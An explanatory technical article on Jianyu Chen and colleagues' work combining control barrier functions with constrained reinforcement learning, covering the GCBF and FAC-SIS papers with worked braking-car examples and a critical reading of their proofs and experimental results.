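# Jianyu Chen's work on control barrier functions and learned safety certificates

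## What a barrier function must do to keep a learned controller safe

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control theory for keeping a physical system, such as a car or a robot, out of dangerous states. It assigns a number to every state of the system, and a limit on how fast that number may change keeps the system from crossing the edge of the safe region. Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and adjusts. Because the program can make dangerous errors while it learns, researchers have tried to combine reinforcement learning with CBFs.

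Jianyu Chen, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, co-authored several papers on control barrier functions and learned safety certificates. He received a doctorate from Berkeley in 2020 and founded the robotics company RobotEra. Most of the recent work on his homepage concerns robot foundation models, large networks that turn images and instructions into movement or predict what a robot will see next. The barrier-function work is older, and most of it is in two papers. In *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (the "GCBF paper" below), Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a barrier condition to limit how a controller may change during training. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (the "joint-synthesis paper"), Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller and a barrier-like function together,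 and they presented the result at a 2022 conference. Haitong Ma, then at Tsinghua, is first author of both papers. Shengbo Eben Li and Sifa Zheng of Tsinghua also worked on both, and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University joined for the second.

### Why a limit on expected cost lets accidents through

The thing that reinforcement learning trains is a policy, a rule that maps the state of the system to an action. It is usually a neural network. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to the reward and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

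J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected cost of policy π and d is a limit that the designer picks. A common choice is a cost of one for an action that breaks a safety rule and zero for any other.

If the limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies it, and the constraint gives the training algorithm no incentive to reduce crashes further. In the GCBF paper, Ma and colleagues argue that a limit on average cost cannot deal with unsafe actions of low probability. They argue that conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, still accepts some violations.

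Setting the limit on expected cost at zero would rule out collisions, since costs are never negative, but the algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from trips the policy has already made. If the cost is one for a crash and zero for everything else, a near miss looks the same as an empty road, and the algorithm gets no useful signal until the policy crashes. In the workshop slides *Joint Synthesis of Safe Control Policies and Safety Certificates*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) call such a cost "posterior" and unsuited to zero violation. A record without crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because a policy that crashes once in a hundred trips on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a hundred trips without a crash.

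A state-wise constraint must hold at every time step, which is much stricter than requiring it to hold on average. According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the system's dynamics. Training therefore needs some way to identify the states that lead to a crash before the first crash happens, and a barrier function can provide this if someone can find a good one.

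### The barrier condition

Let h(s) be a function of the state s that is zero or negative when the state meets the safety requirement and positive when it does not. The safe set is the set of all states with h(s) ≤ 0. Many authors use the opposite sign, so that positive means safe. In a recent tutorial, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the set of currently acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a part of it in which the system can remain. Ma and Chen use "safe set" more loosely, to include every state that is acceptable now, even if the next state might not be.

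That promise is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it forever. Checking this directly would mean following every possible trajectory. The barrier condition replaces that with a test on a single step. If s' is the state that follows s, the condition is

h(s') ≤ (1 − α) h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

If the system starts at a state s₀ with h(s₀) ≤ 0 and meets the condition at every step, then

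h(s₁) ≤ (1 − α) h(s₀) ≤ 0,

h(sₖ) ≤ (1 − α)ᵏ h(s₀) ≤ 0 for every later step k.

The second line follows from applying the first k times, and that is the whole proof. The system may move toward the edge of the safe set, but each step can use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin.

With a margin of 7 m and α = 0.1, the next step may use at most 0.7 m. With α = 0.5 it may use 3.5 m. At α = 1 the condition shrinks to h(s') ≤ 0, and the system may go right up to the edge in one step. A small α therefore means early, gentle caution and a large α means late reaction. (Ma and colleagues call α the "conservativeness coefficient", which is slightly confusing, since a larger value makes the constraint less conservative.)

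The proof assumes that at every step, some available action meets the condition. Most of the difficulty is in showing that such an action exists.

### A car that is safe now and cannot stay safe

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s straight toward a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², cannot steer, and must stay at least 5 m away. Its distance from the obstacle is d and its speed is v. The obvious barrier function is h = 5 − d.

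At a distance of 12 m, h = −7, so the car is in the safe set with 7 m to spare. But stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, or 10 m at 10 m/s. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the 5 m line after about 0.9 s, still moving at 5.5 m/s, and comes to rest 2 m from the obstacle. The state is inevitably unsafe because, although it meets the requirement now, no sequence of actions avoids a later violation. To be safe, the car must be at least 15 m away at 10 m/s and 45 m away at 20 m/s.

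In the joint-synthesis paper, Ma and colleagues give a similar example of two autonomous vehicles whose relative speed is too high and braking force too low. Wang and colleagues computed the effect for a simulated vehicle on a race track. The region from which the vehicle can stay on the track shrinks away from the boundary as its speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs a larger buffer.

The car also shows why a barrier function on distance reacts late. In a simple simulation with steps of 0.1 s, the current speed determines the next distance, and the brake determines the next speed. If the distance is 12 m, it will be 11 m after one step whatever the driver does. After two steps it will be 10.05 m with full braking and 10 m with no braking. Braking takes two steps to affect the distance, so the constraint has relative degree two. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe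 Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines relative degree in discrete time as the number of steps before the control input appears in the constrained quantity. The GCBF paper handles the delay by comparing states separated by that number of steps.

This simulation can also test the one-step condition on h = 5 − d, with α = 0.3 and the car braking fully from 12 m. The car meets the condition for six steps, then fails it on the seventh, at 7 m/s with 1.75 m of margin left. No other action at that step would have helped, because the car's current speed already fixes the next distance. The condition therefore held for 0.6 s when the car could no longer be kept safe.

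A better function counts the stopping distance as well:

g = 5 + v²/10 − d.

At 10 m/s, g is +3 at 12 m, which marks the state as unacceptable, and 0 at 15 m. For a car in continuous motion, full braking reduces v²/10 exactly as fast as it reduces d, so g stays constant. A constant g ≤ 0 satisfies g(s') ≤ (1 − α) g(s), so every state with g ≤ 0 has at least one action that meets the condition. The safety index in the joint-synthesis paper is a function of this kind. It depends on both distance and closing speed, and the algorithm learns its parameters.

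For this car, g can be derived with one line of school physics. Larger systems are harder, and Wang and colleagues stress that no universal formula for a CBF exists. A standard construction for constraints of high relative degree, the high-order CBF, ignores limits on acceleration. On their race track, its set included many states from which the vehicle could not stay safe. A numerical method comes close to the true largest safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and ordinary hardware can handle about six. Some tasks have many more, such as the driving task in the GCBF paper with 41, which is why researchers are interested in learning CBFs.

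### Three facts behind any guarantee

A safety certificate is a function, like g, that proves a system safe if the certificate's conditions hold at every state the system can reach from its possible starting states. For a learned controller, the proof requires three things to be true, and any one of them can be false even when the other two are true.

The certificate must be valid, meaning that some available action meets its condition at every relevant state. The function 5 − d fails this requirement because the car can start at 12 m and 10 m/s. The fix is to use g instead and start the car only in states where g ≤ 0. Testing sampled states can show that a certificate is invalid, but proving it valid also requires an argument about the states between the samples.

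The trained policy must also choose such an action at each of those states, which a valid certificate does not guarantee. The forward-invariance result that Ma and colleagues use in the joint-synthesis paper shows that a valid certificate has policies that keep the system safe, but not that training has found one of them. Even when g is valid, a network that waits half a second before braking from 15 m away travels 5 m, needs another 10 m to stop, and ends up touching the obstacle. The safety proof no longer applies after a missed step, though a violation does not always follow, because the barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

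Finally, the model or the data must match the real system. If a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and ends 2.5 m from the obstacle after starting at g = 0. The time step also matters. In the simulation with steps of 0.1 s, the stopping distance is 10.5 m instead of 10 m, so a car that starts 15 m away stops half a metre inside the forbidden zone. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) bounded this kind of error for a simple system whose velocity the controller sets directly. They proved that the discrete-time guarantee weakens by a term that vanishes as the time step shrinks. A smaller time step does not remove errors in the physics. In their survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) name dependence on a model as a main limitation of CBFs. In the GCBF paper, Ma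 and colleagues acknowledge that their models of the car and the surrounding traffic are both imperfect.

### A constraint in training or a filter at run time

Designers can apply the barrier condition in two places. One is a run-time filter between the policy and the machine. At each step the policy proposes an action, and if that action violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets it. In the car example, if the policy proposed coasting at exactly 15 m and 10 m/s, the filter would replace that action with full braking.

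With a filter, the network no longer has to meet the condition by itself, but the certificate must still be valid and the model accurate. If the certificate is invalid, the filter will at some point have no permitted action to choose, and if the model is wrong, it will allow actions that are unsafe in reality. The filter also has to solve a small optimization problem at every step. This is quick for many continuous-time systems, but Wang and colleagues note that the discrete-time version is generally nonconvex, which makes it much harder to solve reliably.

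A training constraint uses the same condition to guide updates to the network's parameters. After training, the network runs without a safety filter, which avoids the filter's run-time computation and its dependence on noisy state estimates, a concern for humanoid robots. But the network then has to meet the condition with no filter to correct its actions, even at states it may never have visited during training.

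Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles to a goal and tested them in 1,000 random environments. A policy trained with a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of them when the filter stayed on, but in only 38.7% when it was turned off. That was worse than the 51.4% achieved by a policy trained with neither a filter nor a barrier term in its reward, probably because the filter had corrected the first policy's bad actions during training, so the policy never had to learn to avoid proposing them. When the researchers also penalized those proposals in the reward, success without the filter rose to 92.7%, which still left failures in about one environment in fourteen.

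Filters can also operate during training, when the policy is at its worst. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) compare methods separately on safety during training and after convergence, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training behind a filter need not limit what the policy can learn, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

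The GCBF paper and the joint-synthesis paper both include the condition in training, so the network itself has to meet it at every state.

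## Limiting policy updates with a generalized control barrier function

For the braking car, a barrier condition on the next state does not restrict the policy, because the brake cannot change the next distance. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* by comparing states more than one time step apart. Their controller solved an optimization problem at every time step and involved no learning. Chen was not an author, but they thanked him for suggestions in the acknowledgements. He did co-author the GCBF paper, which followed soon afterwards. In it, Ma and colleagues used the same condition to restrict how a neural-network policy may change during training.

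### A condition between states m steps apart

For a constraint of relative degree m, the generalized control barrier function (GCBF) condition is

h(s_{t+m}) ≤ (1 − α)^m h(s_t).

With m = 1, this is the ordinary barrier condition. With a larger m, it skips the states in between, where the action at time t cannot yet affect the distance to the obstacle. The factor (1 − α)^m allows the same loss of margin as m ordinary steps.

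Meeting this condition at every step keeps the system safe only if the first m states are safe. To see why, write the number of any later step as qm + r, where r is between 0 and m − 1. Applying the condition q times gives

h(s_{qm+r}) ≤ (1 − α)^{qm} h(s_r).

The right-hand side is zero or negative if s_r is safe. The trajectory therefore splits into m interleaved chains, and the proof works only if each one starts with a safe state. With m = 2, the even-numbered states depend on s₀ and the odd-numbered ones on s₁. If s₁ is 0.5 m too close to the obstacle and α = 0.3, the condition allows s₃ to be 0.245 m too close and s₅ 0.12 m too close. The violations can continue indefinitely, though they keep shrinking.

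No policy can make an unsafe s₁ safe, because the first action only affects the distance from s₂ onwards. The extra assumption is therefore a condition on the initial state. Ma and colleagues include it in the theorem in their earlier paper, but the definition in the GCBF paper omits it. High-order CBFs, which handle the delay with a chain of functions instead of skipping steps, have a similar restriction. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* explains, they guarantee forward invariance only on the intersection of the sets those functions define.

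### The braking car with m = 2

The doomed car from the previous section, at 12 m and 10 m/s, has a margin of 7 m. Two steps later, its margin is 5.05 m if it brakes fully and 5.00 m if it coasts.

The condition requires 0.85² × 7 = 5.06 m with α = 0.15, which no action can achieve, but only 0.7² × 7 = 3.43 m with α = 0.3, which even coasting achieves. If the car brakes fully from this point, the condition first fails 0.5 s later, when the car has 2.5 m left and is still moving at 7.5 m/s. The ordinary one-step condition with the same α failed at 0.6 s, so looking one step further ahead gave one more step of warning.

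No single value of α suits every speed, because the distance lost in two steps grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. With α = 0.1, a car coasting at 10 m/s meets the condition until its margin falls to 10.5 m, which is the distance it needs to stop in this simulation. At 20 m/s, it meets the condition down to 21 m but needs 41 m to stop. At 5 m/s, it can coast only until its margin falls to 5.3 m, though 2.75 m would be enough to stop.

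*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial partly from the same Tsinghua group, defines two useful terms for this. A state is "initially feasible" if some policy meets the training constraint from there. It is "endlessly feasible" if every policy that meets the constraint keeps leading to states where it can be met again. With α = 0.3, the car's state at 12 m is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible. In the tutorial's own braking example, the barrier function included the square of the speed. With the right coefficient, its safe set matched the largest region from which the car could avoid a crash. After 10,000 iterations, the region in which a trained network stayed safe was close to that largest region.

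### Why the model must look at least m steps ahead

During training, the program starts from a sampled state and uses a model of the car and traffic to predict the state the current policy will reach after m steps. This prediction is called a rollout. Because the model is differentiable, the program can also calculate how a small change in the network's parameters θ would change the predicted h(s_{t+m}).

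Proposition 1 in the GCBF paper is that this rollout must have at least m steps. The proof applies the chain rule to h(s_{t+q}) for some q < m. The parameters affect the constraint only through actions, and by the definition of relative degree, no action has yet affected the constrained quantity. Every term in the gradient is therefore zero, so the gradient cannot guide training.

This result gives the shortest rollout from which the policy can learn anything about the constraint. Ma and colleagues use it to argue that their method needs the fewest possible prediction steps per update. The result does not show that m steps are enough for safety, and they are not enough for the car at 12 m.

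Short rollouts are more accurate, though. If the model predicts that the car in front will hold its speed, but the car brakes at 5 m/s², its predicted position is off by about 0.2 m after 0.3 s and 2.5 m after 1 s. A long rollout can reveal a coming collision that a short one misses, but it depends more on the forecast.

### The policy update

Each update should improve the policy's expected return without breaking the GCBF condition. Solving that problem exactly for a neural network would be very expensive, so Ma and colleagues approximate it near the current parameters. They treat the reward as a cost to minimize and look for a parameter change Δθ that solves

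minimize gᵀΔθ, subject to z + CᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient of the cost, and z measures how far the current policy exceeds the GCBF limits (it is negative if the policy is within them). C holds the gradients of the constraints. The matrix H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour, and δ caps the change in behaviour. The last inequality defines a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the linear approximations should be reasonably accurate.

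The solution has the form Δθ = −H⁻¹(g + Cν)/λ, where λ and ν are multipliers that weigh the trust region and the safety constraints against the cost. (The GCBF paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) The search is therefore over the multipliers, one per constraint plus one for the trust region, instead of thousands of network parameters. The derivation closely follows *Adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem with state constraints* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), whose method is also a baseline in the experiments.

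Sometimes no change inside the trust region meets the constraints. The algorithm then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b,

where b is the gradient of the violated constraint. This moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the constraint value fastest. The formula comes from constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed for limits on expected cost. Recovery makes sense if the policy is at fault. If the sampled state is like the car at 12 m with α = 0.15, where no action meets the condition, no parameter change can fix it.

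The algorithm also assumes that the initial policy is feasible. A randomly initialized network usually is not, so early training may consist largely of recovery toward a feasible policy.

### Loosening the condition when it fails

A small α can cause many recovery steps, during which the policy does not learn its task. Ma and colleagues therefore added a rule that adjusts α during training. At each update the program predicts the total amount ξ by which the policy will exceed its GCBF limits, counting only the excesses. If ξ is above a tolerance, the rule sets

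α ← α + βξ,

where β is a small learning rate. Larger predicted violations thus lead to a looser constraint, and the rule never tightens it again.

This sounds backwards, but it is reasonable when the barrier function is a good one. If h already accounts for stopping distance, any α up to 1 preserves the safety proof, and raising α until some action meets the condition costs only caution. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues point out that α is not a free choice when the system's actions have limits, because a poor value can leave the condition impossible to meet. (They then set α to 0.1 in their own braking example without checking it.)

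If the barrier function depends only on distance, the same rule can remove a correct warning. For the car at 12 m, raising α from 0.15 to 0.3 makes the condition satisfiable, but the car still cannot stop in time. The rule cannot distinguish a condition that is too strict from a state in which a collision is already unavoidable.

### The intersection experiment

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car crossing a six-lane intersection. The car had to follow a reference path to its destination without hitting other vehicles or the edge of the road. The simulator SUMO generated random traffic, and the policy received information on up to eight nearby vehicles. The state had 41 dimensions: six for the car itself, three for its tracking error and four for each of the eight vehicles. The policy controlled steering and acceleration.

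The safety constraint represented each vehicle as two circles, one at the front and one at the rear, and required a minimum distance between the circles of different vehicles. The constraint had a relative degree of three, so the GCBF methods used three-step rollouts. Every method could use up to 2 million simulator interactions.

The experiment had two baselines. The model-based one, from Duan and colleagues, applies the original safety constraint at every step of a longer rollout. When Duan and colleagues tested it on a car that had to drive around a circle as fast as possible without losing stability, it was the only method compared that met all the constraints in all 20 runs. Ma and colleagues ran it with 10-step rollouts, whereas Duan and colleagues had used 30 steps.

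The other baseline was CPO, which uses no model for its updates and learns about danger from the costs it incurs. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far each idealized CPO update can exceed the cost limit, but the bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the value in the intersection experiment, that factor is 9,900. CPO did much better on simulated robots than such a bound would suggest, keeping costs close to their limits. Newer methods such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still build on it.

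| Method | Average violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GCBF, adaptive α | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| GCBF, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Model-based baseline | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| CPO | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The violation figure is a sum of shortfalls in squared distance. Each pair of circles that are too close contributes the required distance squared minus the actual distance squared. If the required distance were 5 m, a pair 4.9 m apart would contribute 0.99. The figure is therefore not a collision rate, and the same average could come from many slight encroachments or a few serious ones. The formula covers only other vehicles, so running off the road does not count.

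The headline 73.83% reduction in violations compares the adaptive version with CPO, which did not use a model. The 24.14% reduction compares the fixed version with the model-based baseline. The second comparison is more informative because both methods used a model. The fixed version also had a slightly better return than that baseline. The adaptive version cut violations by about 66% relative to the same baseline, but it had the worst return of the four methods.

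It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from adapting α. The fixed version used α = 0.3, while the adaptive version started at 0.1, which is much more cautious. At a learning rate of 0.001, a predicted violation of 1 raises α by only 0.001, so reaching 0.3 would take 200 such updates. The lower violations and lower return may largely reflect the cautious starting value. A run with α fixed at 0.1 would have separated the two effects.

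Ma and colleagues also report that the GCBF methods learned 3.36 times faster than the model-based baseline. They counted the interactions each method needed before its average return reached −20, −10 and −5, and compared the averages of these counts. These thresholds are far below the final returns of around −1, so the figure describes the early and middle part of learning. It does not measure how quickly the policies became safe. The figure is very close to the ratio of the rollout lengths, 10/3, which suggests that shorter rollouts account for most of the gain.

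### The test on a real car

The researchers then put a trained controller on a Changan CS55, a production SUV fitted with an industrial computer. Regulations limited them to a two-lane intersection. All the other traffic was virtual and came from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene that tracked the real car's position.

Ma and colleagues chose nine traffic situations, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right. The car slowed down in six of them, steered around other vehicles in four, stopped to wait in two and accelerated out of the way in one, sometimes combining these. This shows that the controller could run on real hardware and had learned more than one way to avoid a collision. They give no failure rate or violation distances for the real car and did not compare the controller with another one. Even with those figures, nine selected cases would be weak evidence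 about rare failures.

### Where the remaining violations come from

Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that the method can optimize a policy "without violating actual safety constraints". They acknowledge in the conclusion that violations "still happened", and the table shows them too. The two statements are compatible only if "actual" means that no physical car had to crash during training. That is true, but the advantage comes from training in simulation, and the CPO baseline had it too.

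One cause is the constraint itself. The safety proof needs the GCBF condition to hold on every trajectory, but the training problem imposes it on the expected value of h(s_{t+m}) over the policy's actions. If half of those actions leave 4 m of margin and the other half end 1 m inside the forbidden zone, the average margin is still positive, at 1.5 m. In the proof of Proposition 1, the constraint's gradient is also averaged over starting states, which would let easy states offset dangerous ones. This is a milder version of the problem the authors found in limits on average cost, because h measures distance and so reflects near misses, and because the average covers only a few steps.

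Ma and colleagues blame the approximate solution. The update satisfies a linear approximation of the constraint, but the real constraint is curved. The trust region limits this error but does not remove it. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the same problem in a later method, where approximation errors can make both ordinary and recovery updates violate the constraints. That method checks each proposed update and shortens it if necessary. The GCBF paper lists settings for a similar search in its experiments, but the published pseudocode does not include one. For future work, Ma and colleagues proposed augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a penalty for constraint violations to the multiplier approach.

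The traffic model was another source of error. It assumed every other vehicle would keep its current speed and turn along an arc of fixed radius, 20 m for a right turn and 30 m for a left. It also took each vehicle's intended direction from SUMO, which a car on a real road would have to infer. The published version of the paper calls this simple model a critical source of uncertainty and suggests planning for the worst case instead.

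With α = 0.3, the car at 12 m could coast even if the solver were exact and the traffic forecast perfect. The intersection constraint has the same weakness because it depends on the vehicles' positions and not on how fast they are approaching each other.

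## Learning the safety certificate and the policy together

Unlike the intersection constraint, the certificate in the joint-synthesis paper accounts for closing speed. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, FAC-SIS (feasible actor-critic with safety index synthesis), adjusts the weight on closing speed during training. Ma lists the paper on his homepage as a best-paper finalist at the 2022 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference.

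### Each half needs the other

A certificate's validity depends on what the system can do. For the braking car, a designer has to know how far full braking lowers the certificate's value, and cannot find this out from a policy that has not yet learned to brake. Training a policy to obey a certificate, in turn, requires a valid certificate, because an invalid one imposes conditions that no action can meet.

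Some earlier methods learned a certificate using a known controller or a model of the system. Others trained a policy under a certificate assumed to be valid. In their workshop slides, Ma and colleagues ask what to do when neither a valid certificate nor a known controller is available. FAC-SIS starts with a rough certificate and an untrained policy and improves both. Unlike the GCBF method, it has no model of the dynamics. Instead, a neural network learns from experience how much each action raises or lowers the certificate's value.

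### The safety index

The certificate is a safety index φ, which should be high in dangerous states and low in safe ones. At every step, the policy must choose an action such that

φ(s') < max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

If φ is zero or negative, it only has to end up below zero, however fast it rises. This is like the barrier condition with α = 1. If φ is greater than η, it has to fall by more than η. The fixed indices in the experiments used η = 0, so any decrease was enough.

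The index itself is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and ḋ is the rate of change of d. When the obstacle is getting closer, ḋ is negative, so the last term adds k times the closing speed. The algorithm learns only three numbers: σ, which adds a margin, n, which shapes the effect of distance, and k, which sets the weight of speed. Because φ includes speed, the brake changes it after one step, and there is no need to compare states several steps apart.

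The designer still has to build into the formula the knowledge that forces change speed first and position later. The designer also has to give the program d and ḋ as inputs, and the code that Ma and colleagues released modifies the simulator to provide them.

The formula also connects φ to safety. A function equal to −1 everywhere would meet the condition at every state without marking any state as unsafe. At the edge of the forbidden zone, the formula gives φ = σ − kḋ. If k is positive and σ is not negative, this can be zero or less only when the obstacle is not getting closer, so a system that keeps φ at or below zero cannot cross the edge.

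### A fault that slow driving does not reveal

For the braking car, take n = 1, σ = 0 and k = 2. The index is then

φ = 5 − d + 2v.

In a 0.1 s step, full braking reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s, which lowers φ by 1. Over the same step the car moves 0.1v metres closer, which raises φ by 0.1v. Above 10 m/s, φ therefore rises even under full braking, so the index is not valid.

When φ = 0, the car can still stop in time at speeds up to 20 m/s, because it has 2v metres to spare and needs v²/10 metres to stop. At higher speeds the index is dangerously wrong. For example, at 30 m/s with 65 m to spare, φ is −5, which should mean that the car is safe, but it needs 90 m to stop.

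If the training data contained no speeds above 10 m/s, the fault would never show. Full braking would meet the condition in every recorded state, so nothing would cause the algorithm to change k.

Raising k to 6 would make the index valid up to 30 m/s, but the car would then need 60 m to spare at 10 m/s, even though 10 m is enough at that speed. A smaller exponent, n = 0.5, works better with k = 0.32. Full braking in continuous motion then keeps φ from rising above zero at any speed, and the car needs only about 25 m to spare at 10 m/s. So the formula can produce a reasonable index for this car, but the algorithm needs data from fast driving to find it.

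### A multiplier for every state

The condition on φ applies separately at every state, and a continuous system has infinitely many states. The usual way to handle a constraint is to give it a multiplier, which acts as a price on violations. Since nobody can store infinitely many prices, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a neural network λ(s) that outputs a price for any state. Chen was a co-author. FAC-SIS uses the same network in the function

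L(π, λ, φ) = E_s{ −v^π(s) + λ(s)·[φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}] },

where v^π(s) is the return that policy π expects from state s. The policy is trained to make L small and the multiplier network to make it large. If the policy meets the condition with room to spare, λ(s) falls to zero. If the condition only just holds and limits the reward, λ(s) settles at a finite value. If no action can meet it, λ(s) grows without limit, and the algorithm caps it at λ_max.

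The original feasible actor-critic limited the expected future cost from each state and did not use a safety index. Ma and colleagues tested it on two tasks in Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 10% unsafe actions per episode. The method exceeded the limit in 3 of 100 test episodes on one task and 8 of 100 on the other, while three methods that limit only the average cost exceeded it in 47 to 77. It also earned the lowest return in both tasks, which is in tension with the paper's theorem that the best return under state-wise limits is at least as high as under an average limit. If every starting state can be made safe, the two best returns can only be equal, because a policy that respects the limit from each state also respects it on average.

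The multiplier network is hard to train, and Ma and colleagues acknowledged that it can oscillate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, retested the method on eight tasks and found pronounced oscillations. The multipliers react late to changes in the policy, and an update meant for one state also changes the multipliers at neighbouring states. When the robot moved fast, the network gave a high value almost everywhere, so it no longer distinguished hazards from open ground. Zhang and colleagues made training steadier by adding a quadratic penalty and fitting the network to a calculated target. They did not test this version with a learned safety index.

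### Three updates at three speeds

To measure how good an index is, Ma and colleagues define the loss

J(φ) = E_s{ [φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}]⁺ },

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The loss is the average amount by which φ exceeds its limit under the best policy for that index. A valid index should have a loss of zero. They then combine the learning of the index, the multipliers and the policy into one problem:

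min over φ, max over λ, min over π of L(π, λ, φ).

The algorithm updates the policy every 3 gradient steps, the multipliers every 12 and the index every 24. The index changes most slowly so that the policy has time to adapt to each version. Otherwise the algorithm might change the index when the problem was that the policy had not yet learned to brake. Each state's effect on the index is proportional to λ(s), so the states where the policy cannot meet the condition have the most influence.

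Gradient descent can move the index in the wrong direction. Suppose the data for the braking car consist of two states, both at 15 m/s, one with 30 m to spare and the other with 29 m. The policy always brakes fully, n = 1, σ = 0, η = 0, and k starts just below 2. At the first state φ is just below zero, and a smaller k would keep it below zero after the step. At the second state φ is already positive, and a larger k would make braking lower it more. Gradient descent on the loss J lowers k to about 1.97 and stops, leaving a violation of 0.52 at the second state. Raising k to 3 would remove the violation at both states, but J would rise before it fell.

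### What the theorems prove

According to Theorem 10 in the joint-synthesis paper, the policy, multipliers and index converge to a local optimum with probability one. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues describe the result as "the optimal safe policies and valid safety certificates", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In the two-state example, k = 1.97 is a local optimum of J, but the index is invalid. Only a loss of zero would mean that the policy meets the condition in the sampled states, and the unsampled states would still be unchecked.

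The proof also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the states and actions are bounded, and the networks are smooth. Ma and colleagues further assume that the value function, which estimates future reward, is fully updated before each policy step. They argue that the algorithm would still converge if the error in this function were bounded. That may be true, but it could then converge to the wrong solution.

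The theorem also assumes that the multipliers' learning rate keeps falling relative to the policy's, and the index's relative to the multipliers'. The published settings do not meet this assumption, because the policy's learning rate falls to a thirtieth of its initial value while the multipliers' rate stays constant. By the end of training, the multipliers' nominal rate is slightly higher than the policy's, after allowing for the update intervals.

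Lemma 6 has a more basic problem. It is supposed to show that minimizing L over φ is the same as minimizing the violation loss J. It states that, with the best policy π* and multipliers λ*,

L(π*, λ*, φ) = λ_max·J(φ) + Δ,

where Δ is the negative of the expected return. Ma and colleagues treat Δ as a constant that does not depend on φ, and their slides label it "irrelevant". But π* is the best policy that obeys the constraint set by φ. A different index allows different actions, which changes the policy and its return, so Δ changes too.

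This can change which index is selected. Suppose one index has no violations and allows a return of 10, while another has an average violation of 0.01 and allows a return of 12. With λ_max = 100, L is −10 for the first and −11 for the second, so minimizing L selects the index with violations. A large enough λ_max would reverse the choice. The lemma requires only that λ_max exceed the largest multiplier at states where some action is permitted, which does not rule out accepting violations for a higher return.

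Ma and colleagues cite the envelope theorem as proof that the two losses have the same minimum. Under suitable conditions, the theorem lets the algorithm calculate the gradient of L with respect to φ while holding the policy and multipliers fixed, but it does not make Δ constant. The gradient also includes states where the policy meets the condition exactly and λ(s) is positive. At those states, the update loosens the index to gain reward even though the policy does not violate the condition.

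The slides define J using the policy with the smallest possible violation instead of the one with the best return. This definition fits the purpose better because it counts only violations that no policy could avoid.

A valid index would not by itself show that the trained policy is safe. The paper's forward-invariance result, Lemma 3, which comes from earlier work by Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka, shows only that safe policies exist.

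### Results in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues tested FAC-SIS in six Safety Gym environments, with five random seeds in each. A simulated robot had to reach a goal or push an object to it while avoiding obstacles of different sizes. Some obstacles were solid pillars, and others were marked areas that the robot could physically enter. The baselines included CPO and two other methods that limit expected cost, all with the cost limit set to zero. The researchers also ran feasible actor-critic with two fixed indices, one based on distance alone and one they had tuned by hand.

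The converged FAC-SIS policy had no violations in any environment. Each of the three expected-cost methods had violations in every environment. The distance-only index had the worst safety record, as the braking car example would suggest. The handcrafted index worked with small obstacles but still led to some violations with large ones. The robot could still hit obstacles during FAC-SIS training, because there is no filter to block unsafe actions while the policy is learning.

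Safety reduced the reward somewhat. FAC-SIS earned about as much as the other methods on the pushing task but less on the goal task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran FAC-SIS again in four environments for a follow-up paper without Chen, *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*. It was safe there too, but they found it overly cautious, even though its update can in theory loosen the index to gain reward. They added a penalty on large values of σ, n and k. With the penalty, the return was 8% to 61% higher than that of the best other safe method, and violations still converged to zero.

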